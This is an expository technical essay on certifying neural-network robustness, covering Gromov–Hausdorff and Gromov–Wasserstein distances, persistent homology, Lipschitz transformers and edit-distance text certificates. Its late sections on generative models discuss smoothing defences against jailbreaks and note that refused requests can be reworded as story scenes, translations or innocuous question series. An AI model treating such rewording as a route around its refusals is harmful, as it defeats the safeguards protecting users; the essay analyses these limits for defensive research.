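A network $f$ pairs every input with an output, so it supplies one particular correspondence between the input space $X$ and its image $f(X)$. Abdullaev (2026), in *Gromov–Hausdorff distance and stability of dynamical systems*, defines the distortion of a single map in this way. What it would guarantee for a classifier follows from the definition, as an illustration rather than an established defence. If the distortion is $D$, then

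$$d(f(x), f(x')) \le d(x,x') + D.$$

A Lipschitz constant multiplies the input change, whereas distortion adds a fixed amount $D$ to it. With $\ell_2$ distances and a margin $m$, the margin argument gives a certified radius of $m/\sqrt2 - D$. If $D$ is at least $m/\sqrt2$, the argument certifies no perturbation, however small, because a map with finite distortion can be discontinuous. For example, the map that adds $D$ to every nonnegative number and leaves negative numbers unchanged has distortion $D$ but no finite Lipschitz constant.

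The GH distance between $X$ and $f(X)$ is at most $D/2$, since pairing each point $x$ with $f(x)$ is one of the candidate pairings. But a small GH distance does not imply a small $D$, because the best pairing may be a different one. Five maps on the set {0, 1, 10} show how the two quantities differ.

| Map | Lipschitz constant | Distortion | GH distance from {0, 1, 10} to its image |
|---|---|---|---|
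| Leave every point in place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Double every number | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Divide every number by 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Send every number to 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The swap sends the inputs 0 and 1, which are 1 apart, to outputs that are 10 apart. The image is still {0, 1, 10}, so the GH distance is zero. This distance doesn't depend on which input goes to which output, so it guarantees nothing about the map in use.

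A large GH distance isn't evidence of instability either. No map is more stable than the constant map, but its GH distance is 5, the same as for doubling every number. Dividing a network's logits by 10 doesn't change its predictions or its resistance to attack, but dividing every number by 10 in this example produces a GH distance of 4.5.

A useful classifier also has to give similar logits to very different inputs, such as photographs of cats in different poses and against different backgrounds. For images in the CIFAR-10 format, the input space has an $\ell_2$ diameter of 55.4. If a network's logit vectors all lie within 10 of one another, the GH distance is at least 22.7 and the distortion at least 45.4, however robust the network is. The distortion guarantee would then need a margin above 64, but no margin in such a network can exceed 14.1 if it predicts more than one class.

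### Inputs that are themselves shapes

The GH distance is better suited to inputs such as point clouds, which are sets of points from, for example, a laser scan. If an attacker moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, no distance within the cloud changes by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the GH distance between the original and altered clouds is at most $\varepsilon$. If the whole cloud is rotated, the GH distance between the original and rotated clouds is zero. This is useful for recognising a chair from any angle, but less suitable for handwriting, where a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A classifier that distinguishes the two can't be stable under the GH distance, because their shapes are at distance zero.

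The Hausdorff distance between two sets depends on their orientation. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) studies this distance for networks that process sets. These networks typically pass each point through the same small network, combine the resulting vectors, and pass the combination through a second network. Combining the vectors by taking the maximum of each coordinate is Lipschitz under the Hausdorff distance, with a constant of $\sqrt d$ for vectors with $d$ coordinates. If the Hausdorff distance between two sets of vectors is $h$, each coordinate's maximum differs by at most $h$, so the combined vectors differ by at most $\sqrt d\,h$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The whole network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\sqrt d$ times the product of the two networks' constants.

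Averaging has no finite Lipschitz constant under the Hausdorff distance. If one cloud has 99 points at 0 and one at 1, and another has one point at 0 and 99 at 1, the Hausdorff distance between them is zero, but their averages are 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging does have a constant of 1 under the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. The better choice between averaging and taking the maximum therefore depends on the threat model. An attacker who adds one distant point to a cloud of 1,000 can change the maximum by almost the point's full distance from the cloud, but the average by only about a thousandth of that distance. Nikolentzos and Skianis also show that combining the vectors with attention, which weights each by a learned score, can fail to be Lipschitz under any of the three distances they consider.

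### Persistent homology

A network that is stable under the GH distance has to give the same output for every rotation and reflection of a cloud. Persistent homology describes a cloud by its holes at different scales, and rotations and reflections don't change this description. As discs of radius $\alpha$ around the points of a flat cloud grow, they merge, form loops around empty areas, and eventually fill them. A persistence diagram records each loop as a point $(b, d)$, where $b$ is the radius at which the loop appears and $d$ is the radius at which it fills. For the four corners of a square with side 1, neighbouring discs touch at radius 0.5 and all four reach the centre at 0.707, so the diagram is the single point (0.5, 0.707).

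The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by matching their points so that the largest move is as small as possible. A point can also match the diagonal, where $b = d$, which represents a loop that fills as soon as it appears. Removing the square's loop therefore moves its point by half the loop's lifetime, or 0.104. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 theorem by Chazal and colleagues that the bottleneck distance is Lipschitz in the GH distance, so two clouds of nearly the same shape have nearly the same diagram.

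*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (Chen, 2024) uses diagrams to compare a network's input data with its output data. Its measure, TopoLip, multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant on distributions of data by the constant of the step that produces the diagrams. That step is the same for every network, so TopoLip ranks networks in the same order as the first constant alone. Comparing the diagrams directly has the same weakness as the GH distance, since swapping 1 and 10 leaves the diagram of {0, 1, 10} unchanged. Chen's analysis of layers with random weights favours attention over convolution. In experiments, attention models were also generally more robust to corrupted data, but this is only weak evidence that they are more robust to attack.

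### A certified classifier of shapes

Agerberg and colleagues use persistence diagrams of individual inputs to certify robustness. Their Stable Rank Network lists half the lifetime of each loop in a diagram, longest first. If the bottleneck distance between two diagrams is $\varepsilon$, corresponding entries in their lists differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The list then passes through five layers of $\ell_\infty$-distance neurons, which are also 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is half the margin.

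The paper reverses the inequality in this condition. For a margin $M$ and a Lipschitz constant $K$, it describes the classifier as robust for every $\varepsilon \ge M/(2K)$, which would certify large perturbations but not small ones, when the condition should be $\varepsilon < M/(2K)$. Its results follow the correct version, since certified accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ grows.

The test data, ORBIT5K, consist of 5,000 clouds of 1,000 points each in the unit square. A simple formula generates the points of each cloud one by one from a random start, and the task is to tell which of five parameter values produced the cloud. Agerberg and colleagues compare their network with Perslay, an ordinary network for persistence diagrams, and attack Perslay with a gradient method.

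| Bottleneck radius | Perslay, accuracy under attack | Stable Rank Network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.00001 | 27.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.01 | 27.4% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 24.8% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 51.3% |

Perslay's figures are upper bounds on its robust accuracy and the other network's are lower bounds, so the true gap at each radius is at least as large as the table shows. The radii are also large enough to matter, since the average bottleneck distance between diagrams from different classes ranges from 2.7 to 19.4.

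However, the comparison concerns changes to diagrams, not to point clouds. The attack on Perslay edits the diagram and can add points very close to the diagonal, which barely increases the size of the perturbation. The procedure does not ensure that any cloud of 1,000 points has the edited diagram. Perslay may therefore be less fragile against an attacker who can only move points in the cloud.

The certificate does carry over to clouds, but the distance it covers there needs some care. Agerberg and colleagues build their diagrams from alpha complexes, which have the same holes as the growing discs. If the Hausdorff distance between two clouds is $\varepsilon$, enlarging the discs around one cloud by $\varepsilon$ covers everything that the other cloud's discs covered. The diagrams are then at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so a bottleneck radius $r$ certifies every cloud within a Hausdorff distance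 of $r$. For the GH distance, a slightly weaker guarantee follows from the geometry of discs:

1. A group of discs of radius $\alpha$ has a point in common exactly when their centres fit inside one disc of radius $\alpha$. Knowing which groups do so at each radius is enough to find all the loops.

2. The smallest disc that contains the centres $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ has a radius $\rho$ given by

$$\rho^2 = \max_w \frac12 \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \|x_i - x_j\|_2^2,$$

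where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1.

3. If no distance between centres grows by more than $D$, then $\rho$ grows by at most $D/\sqrt2$.

4. A correspondence with distortion $D$ therefore keeps the diagrams within $D/\sqrt2$ of each other. For the best correspondence, $D$ is twice the GH distance, so the bottleneck distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times the GH distance.

A bottleneck radius of $r$ thus covers every flat cloud within a GH distance of $r/\sqrt2$. Agerberg and colleagues multiply the coordinates of their diagrams by 1,000, so these distances are tiny in the units of the original square. With disc radii as the scale, the 74.6% at radius 0.1 refers to moving each point by up to 0.0001, and radius 1 allows movements of up to 0.001. For comparison, 1,000 evenly spread points would be about 0.03 apart.

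An attacker who can add points has more power. Adding one point at the centre of a square of four points removes its only loop, because the discs fill the square at the moment the loop would have appeared. The Hausdorff distance between the original and new clouds is 0.707, far more than a typical small movement, although the four original points do not move.

### Comparing two networks as maps

Cubas and Crisóstomo (2026), in *Flexibility of Topological Entropy and Factor Persistence in the C^0-Gromov Hausdorff Topology*, use a GH distance between maps that comes from the study of dynamical systems, where the same map acts again and again. Let $f$ map a space $X$ to itself and $g$ map $Y$ to itself. The maps are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if there are translations $i: X \to Y$ and $j: Y \to X$ that change no distance by $\varepsilon$ or more, leave no point of the target space further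 than $\varepsilon$ from their image, and satisfy

$$d_Y\big(g(i(x)),\, i(f(x))\big) < \varepsilon, \qquad d_X\big(j(g(y)),\, f(j(y))\big) < \varepsilon$$

for every $x$ and $y$. Translating a point and then applying $g$ must give nearly the same result as applying $f$ and then translating. This is not quite a distance in the usual sense, because the triangle inequality holds only with an extra factor of 2.

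A classifier maps images to logits rather than a space to itself, so an adaptation would need to match the inputs and the outputs of two networks separately. That freedom would be unhelpful, because exchanging the cat and dog logits preserves every distance between logit vectors. A correct network and a copy with those two logits exchanged would be at distance zero and equally stable, even though the copy misclassifies every cat and dog.

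Two networks with the same inputs and classes can do without translations. Suppose their logit vectors differ by at most $\eta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm at every input, and the first network has a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a margin $m$ at some image. Switching networks can shrink a gap between two logits by at most $\sqrt2\,\eta$, so the second network makes the same prediction throughout the radius

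$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L} - \frac{\eta}{L}.$$

With $m = 1.2$, $L = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the radius falls from 0.283 to 0.25. The second network's own Lipschitz constant doesn't affect this radius, and it could be very large if that network's logits contain small, rapid oscillations.

Results on dynamical systems confirm that closeness between maps is a poor guide to their sensitivity. Cubas and Crisóstomo prove that every continuous map of a compact space onto itself has maps arbitrarily close to it with any chosen topological entropy, from zero to infinity. Topological entropy measures how quickly the number of distinguishable trajectories grows, so a very orderly system and a very chaotic one can be very close in Gromov-Hausdorff distance.

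Abdullaev proposes a different GH distance for dynamical systems, which does satisfy the triangle inequality, and asks whether stability is preserved when a sequence of systems approaches a limit. Here, a resting point is stable if everything that starts close enough to it stays close forever. If the two ends of the interval from 0 to 1 stay fixed and every other point drifts towards 1, then 0 is an unstable resting point. A separate resting point added at $-1/n$ is stable because it has no close neighbours. As $n$ grows, the system marked at $-1/n$ approaches the original one marked at 0, so the limit is unstable even though every system in the sequence is stable.

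The example works because the pairing separates 0 from the rest of the interval, which a continuous map cannot do. Abdullaev proves that if only continuous maps may pair the two systems, a limit of stable systems is stable. Even then, every stable system has unstable systems arbitrarily close to it.

### A classifier's distances and a person's

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, compare two ways of measuring the distance between two images. Let $d_1(x,x')$ be the distance between the features that a classifier extracts from the images, and $d_2(x,x')$ the distance a person perceives between the images. An adversarial example is an image that is close to the original in $d_2$ and has the same true class, but the classifier predicts a different class for it.

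Their main theorem assumes that a classifier almost never gives different predictions to images within some small distance $\delta_1$ in its own features. Such a classifier is robust if and only if closeness to a person implies closeness to the classifier:

$$d_2(x,x') < \delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; d_1(x,x') < \delta_1.$$

This comparison avoids the main fault of the GH distance, because it keeps each image paired with itself. The distortion of that pairing would also be informative, because if $d_1$ and $d_2$ never differ by more than $D$, a change that a person perceives as size $\delta$ has size at most $\delta + D$ under the classifier's metric.

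Wang and colleagues conclude that a single unnecessary feature is enough to destroy robustness. Suppose a person judges images only by $x_1$, but the classifier's score is $x_1 + 0.01x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 200 adds 2 to the score, but the person sees no relevant difference. The conclusion assumes that an attacker can change $x_2$ without limit. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, an attacker could add only 0.005 to the score through $x_2$, so a slight dependence on an irrelevant feature may be harmless under an ordinary threat model.

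They also conclude that the choice of norm doesn't matter if the classifier and the person use the same features. This is true only in the sense that a small enough change in one norm is small in any other, and a certified radius that is useful in one norm can still be useless in another.

Wang and colleagues point out that a constant classifier satisfies their definition too. The larger practical obstacle is that nobody has a formula for $d_2$. In malware detection, running a file in a virtual machine can reveal whether it is malicious, but it doesn't give a distance.

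### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is a relative of the GH distance that is easier to approximate. It gives each point a weight and replaces the correspondence with a coupling $\gamma$, which can split a point's weight among several partners. It also averages the changes in distance instead of taking the largest. Mémoli and colleagues define it for $p \ge 1$ as

$$d_{GW,p}(X,Y) = \inf_\gamma \frac12\left(\iint |d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')|^p \, d\gamma(x,y)\, d\gamma(x',y')\right)^{1/p}.$$

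Averaging can hide the rare large change that matters to an attacker. If one of the two most distant points in a set of 1,000 equally weighted points moves 10 units further from all the others, the GH distance between the old and new sets is 5, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance with $p = 1$ is at most 0.01. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is still zero when a map only swaps equally weighted points, so it can't certify a network's map either.

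The related Gromov-Wasserstein distance can help to detect attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., 2026) compares an image's neighbours in two spaces, one of features that a convolutional network extracts and one of images after a secret rounding. The rounding turns each pixel value into an integer and moves it to a neighbouring prime number. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41, depending on a secret bit. An attack that moves an image towards the wrong class changes its neighbours much more in the feature space than in the space of rounded images. The detector measures this mismatch with an approximate Gromov-Wasserstein distance and a comparison of the neighbours' labels, at a local and a global scale. A standard classifier then decides whether the image is clean or attacked.

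On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate for 12 of 13 kinds of attack. The exception was Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways and was detected with 85.7% accuracy. When an attacker who knew the design but not the secret bits optimised against the detector, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets.

At the usual budgets, rounding mostly doesn't absorb small perturbations, although Kaul and colleagues explain the method partly by saying that it does. With four-digit integers, rounding absorbs a change of at most 0.0018, while the smallest step in an 8-bit image is 0.0039. Rounding also moves a pixel by less than one such step, so the second space is very close to the original pixels. The contrast between pixels and learned features may therefore matter more than the prime numbers.

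The proof of detection is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives a lower bound on the difference between clean and attacked images, but this bound can be zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. A positive bound depends on assumptions about how the network's features respond to small changes. The detector leaves the underlying classifier as sensitive to small input changes as before, so any attack that it misses still changes the prediction.

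## Stability for text and large language models

The guarantees for images assume that a small enough change to the input never changes the right answer, but with text even the smallest possible change can alter it.

### Why the account of images does not carry over

Text consists of separate symbols, so the smallest change replaces, inserts or deletes one character or one word. That can be enough to reverse the right answer:

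- The drug is safe.
- The drug is not safe.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a text calls a drug safe, and inserting one word turns a sentence that does into one that doesn't. The "safe" logit exceeds the "unsafe" logit by $m_1$ for the first sentence and falls short of it by $m_2$ for the second. The inserted word changes the gap between the logits by $m_1 + m_2$, so the gap's Lipschitz constant per word is at least $m_1 + m_2$. The certified radius at the first sentence is therefore at most $m_1/(m_1 + m_2)$, which is less than one word. A classifier with a radius above one word there would misclassify one of the two sentences. Changing a single character can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The drug is now safe" becomes "The drug is not safe".

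Large changes can also leave the meaning almost intact. "This medicine poses no danger" shares no word with "The drug is safe".

Language models convert text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector. Distances between these vectors are easy to calculate, but they don't measure differences in meaning. "Safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar contexts, so training may give them similar vectors. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, point out that the right distance depends on the task. "I am happy" and "I am sad" have the same grammatical structure but opposite sentiments, so the distance between them should be small for a classifier of structure and large for a classifier of sentiment. They also note that much of the vector space is "dead space" that corresponds to no text.

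### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Almost all large language models are transformers, whose main component is self-attention. For each token, self-attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens. In the standard version, the weights are the softmax of dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm.

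The simplest case has one number $x_i$ per token and a fixed weight $a$. The output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

If $x_i = 0$, all $N$ tokens have the same weight and $f_i$ is their plain average. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards the tokens on one side, and this matters more if the tokens are far apart. The slope at that point is

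$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \ldots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance is unbounded, so the slope is too. For example, if $a = 1$ and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, the slope for the first token is 67. Moving that token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to about 5.8.

The growth comes from the dot products, which multiply inputs by one another, as $x^2$ does. Softmax isn't the cause, since its own Lipschitz constant is 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) confirms this on attention scores from the language model GPT-2, with measured values of up to 0.4999.

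Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and colleagues for $n$ tokens whose vectors have norms of at most $R$:

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2 R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix that turns two vectors into an attention score, and $W_V$ is the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging. If both matrices have norm 1 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the bound for a single attention layer is about 122 when $R = 1$ and about 11,000 when $R = 10$. Most transformers control the size of their vectors with layer normalization, but Brau and colleagues note that this step can magnify changes enormously when the entries of a vector are nearly equal.

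Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih instead replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two tokens, which they call L2 attention. When each token is a single number, the weights are proportional to $e^{-(x_i - x_j)^2}$, so a token far enough away to raise the variance gets almost no weight. The table gives the slope for the first of three tokens at 0, $s$ and $-s$.

| $s$ | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
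|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

When tokens are full vectors, L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the same matrix transforms both tokens being compared. The proved bound on this constant still grows with the text length $N$, roughly as $\log N$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\sqrt{N}\log N$ in the $\ell_2$ norm.

The change reduces accuracy somewhat. On a character-prediction task, a two-layer transformer had a test loss of 1.061 with ordinary attention and 1.246 with L2 attention scaled to a constant below 1. Adding layers closed most of the gap, with best losses of 1.017 and 1.029, respectively. These experiments measured prediction and ease of training but did not test resistance to attack.

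A language model without a global Lipschitz constant is not necessarily easy to attack. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, so the ratio of output change to input change has a largest value among them. But there are too many texts to check, and the usual method of proving a bound for every possible input vector fails without a global constant.

### Transformers with an enforced constant

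Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, trained transformers that keep a finite bound throughout training. Their method has four parts:

1. Each residual layer takes a weighted average of its input and its block's output, instead of adding them. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the layer.

2. Attention divides the dot products by the length $d$ of the vectors instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz when the token vectors have a size of at most 1.

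3. The network has no layer normalization, and it divides the activation function GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289.

4. After every training step, the method limits the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen cap. An optimiser called Muon, whose steps have a known maximum size, makes this easier to enforce.

The overall bound comes from limiting how large the vectors can become at each layer, using that limit to bound the attention there, and then combining the layers. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

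| Cap on the weights | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | None | 39.4% |

The model that matched the ordinary one also needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless for certification because, with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be around $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store.

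The true constant may be much smaller than this bound, as with other bounds that combine layers one by one. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests the model stays far from the worst case.

A much smaller model, with two million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a larger standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the standard model may not have been carefully tuned. A model can therefore have a low Lipschitz constant and still predict well on a small task, but there is no evidence yet that this holds for larger tasks.

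Even a bound of 10 guarantees little when a word is replaced. Token vectors in these models have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing a word can move a vector by up to 2. The bound then allows the logits to move by up to 20, also measured by root mean square. Because this measure averages over the whole vocabulary, an individual logit could move much further. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on image classifiers.

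Work in 2026 has not closed this gap. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions such networks can represent. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their two-billion-parameter image classifier because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

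### Certificates that count edits

Another approach is to measure changes to the text itself. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this distance to certify text classifiers. As with images, the certified radius is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival, divided by the gap's Lipschitz constant. Here the constant is the most that one edit can change the gap. The result is rounded down because edits come in whole numbers. With a gap of 2.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is 2, so no two edits can change the prediction.

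Finding the Lipschitz constant requires a distance that also works inside the network, where the text is a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. They bound each layer's constant in this distance and multiply the bounds. During training, they divide each layer's output by its constant, so the whole classifier is 1-Lipschitz.

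The table shows, for each set of texts, the version of the paper's classifier with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The last two columns give accuracy under an attack that searches for damaging edits.

| Texts | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Attacked, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 62.2% | 46.5% |
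| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 45.3% | 26.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 67.4% | 59.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 92.0% | 79.3% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts. On AG-News, checking every possible single edit gave a true robust accuracy of 62.1%, so the shortfall at one edit comes from loose proofs rather than successful attacks. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the certificate.

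However, the constraint sharply reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training reached 86% to 89% accuracy with no certified texts, while the 1-Lipschitz versions reached 63% to 67%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 56%.

These classifiers have a single convolutional layer, and extending the method to transformers is difficult. Besides the problem with attention, transformers usually group characters into tokens, and a bound would have to account for how changing one character alters the grouping. Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. If a classifier correctly labels "The drug is now safe" and is certified to keep that label under any one-character edit, it must mislabel "The drug is not safe".

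### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a distance between texts. They measure distance between the representations at some hidden layer $k$, and compare it with the change in loss instead of the change in output. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the volatility is

$$\sigma_k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[\frac{|\ell(x,y) - \ell(x',y')|}{d_k(x,x')}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss, $d_k$ is the distance between the two representations, and $(x',y')$ is another random example from the data. A model is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous at that layer if its average volatility over the data is below $\varepsilon$.

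The loss takes the correct answer into account, so a model can treat "safe" and "not safe" very differently and still have low volatility, provided that it classifies both correctly. But the definition averages over pairs of examples, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers the worst pair. What follows is a statement about probability. If a pair is at most $\delta$ apart and its losses differ by at least $\eta$, its ratio is at least $\eta/\delta$. Such pairs can therefore make up at most a share

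$$\frac{\varepsilon\delta}{\eta}$$

of all random pairs, since otherwise the average ratio would exceed $\varepsilon$.

Sun and colleagues claim a stronger result. For any group of examples $A$, they bound the share of examples near $A$ whose loss differs, on average, by more than $\eta$ from that of the rest of the data. In an unbounded representation space, the limit is $\varepsilon\delta/(\eta(1 - P[A]))$, where $P[A]$ is the group's share of the data. This bound is false for small groups. Suppose 1% of examples form a tight cluster with a loss of 1, and the rest lie 10 units away with a loss of 0. The average volatility is just under 0.002. If $A$ is the cluster, $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the formula gives a limit of 0.4%, but the true share is 100%. The error is assuming that a random example is likely to fall near $A$, when here the chance is only 1%.

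Even a correct version would not certify robustness against attack, because it would describe random examples, while an attacker deliberately writes unusual ones. It would also limit movement in the hidden layer but not how far a changed word can move the representation.

Knowledge continuity may still be useful as a measure. Averaged over layers, it explained 35% of the variation in how often TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, succeeded against several language models. Penalising volatility during training raised GPT-2's accuracy under this attack from 63.9% to 87.8% on film reviews. Sun and colleagues chose which layers to penalise partly based on how TextFooler behaved, but accuracy under a different attack also rose, from 54.9% to 90.6%.

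### What is certified for generative models

A generative model writes an answer of many tokens, so the first difficulty is defining what should stay the same when the prompt changes slightly. The section on certified language models in Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey describes only the edit-distance classifier. For models that generate text, researchers have instead used randomized smoothing to certify a simpler decision, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request. A prompt that gets around a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

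*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The defense assumes that the attacker can't alter the system's own instructions and template. Its guarantee comes from counting votes, not from a Lipschitz constant. A changed token can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If the changes are visible in a share $\Delta$ of the copies, they can reduce the share of votes for refusal by at most $\Delta$, so a majority still votes to refuse if that share exceeded $1/2 + \Delta$ before the changes.

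Suppose a request has 100 tokens and each copy shows ten of them. One changed token is visible in 10% of copies, so a certificate requires a vote of more than 60%. Six changed tokens raise the requirement to 97.8%. With seven, at least one of them is visible in more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the decision. Showing fewer tokens per copy would increase the radius, but the model would have to recognise a harmful request from less of its text.

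Cheng and colleagues publish a condition that is too weak, because it requires refusal to lead by more than $2\Delta - 1$ when the lead must exceed $2\Delta$. If each copy shows five of ten tokens, one changed token is visible in half the copies. Their rule would certify a 60% vote for refusal, although the change could reduce that vote to 10%. The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so it doesn't cover attacks that append text, even though their threat model includes insertions.

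As an empirical defence, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result does not depend on the faulty condition.

Other work from 2026 seeks similar guarantees. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general, and its method applies to models whose parameters are secret. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes certificates for conversations with several turns. Neither approach proves that everything a model writes will be harmless.

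### Why a new prompt escapes the guarantee

A certificate for word vectors covers a ball around the vectors of one text. Someone typing into a chatbot can only choose different tokens and can't move a vector slightly. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and the certified radius is 0.1, the ball contains no other text, so the certificate is correct but doesn't rule out any attack that this person could type.

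Certificates that count changed tokens cover only close variants of a text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about $2 \times 10^{37}$ prompts differ from a given 100-token prompt in at most six places, out of about $10^{470}$ prompts of that length. An attacker whose request is refused can rewrite it as a scene in a story, a translation exercise or a series of innocent-looking questions, with hardly a token in common with the original. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that even models trained to be safe remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which work through ordinary language. To stop such an attacker, a guarantee would have to cover every prompt with the same harmful purpose, and neither edit distance nor distance between word vectors identifies that set.

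## What a proof of stability leaves open about security

Certificates for images, like those for text, cover only close variants of one input. The full statement of the guarantee makes several other limits clear.

### The full statement of a certificate

Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $x$ be an input. A certificate of radius $r$ is a proof that

$$\arg\max_i f_\theta(x + \delta)_i = \arg\max_i f_\theta(x)_i \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < r.$$

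A proof of stability takes the input, the weights and the norm as fixed and assumes exact arithmetic. Security requirements are usually much broader. The European Union's AI Act, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The quoted requirement doesn't limit those outsiders to small changes in the input.

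| Part of the certificate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The prediction stays the same | Whether it should have changed |
| Every change smaller than $r$ in one norm | Larger changes, and changes that are small in some other sense |
| Exact arithmetic | Rounding in the certifier and in the network |
| The weights $\theta$ | Tampering with the weights or the training data |
| The input $x$ | Every input outside the ball around $x$ |

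The restriction to one input matters because attackers can often choose where to start. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. If an attacker has ten photographs of the same object, each with an independent 73.2% chance of a certified correct answer, the chance that at least one lacks such an answer is about 96%, though that photograph may still be safe.

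### When the unchanged answer is the error

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change, but it doesn't ensure that the output changes when it should. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the failure to respond to meaningful changes "excessive invariance". An attacker can exploit it by changing what an image shows without changing the network's answer.

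Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem using an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers are the logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG19's 28.7%. A gradient-based search found pictures of the same kind for an ordinary 152-layer network, though their logits matched only approximately.

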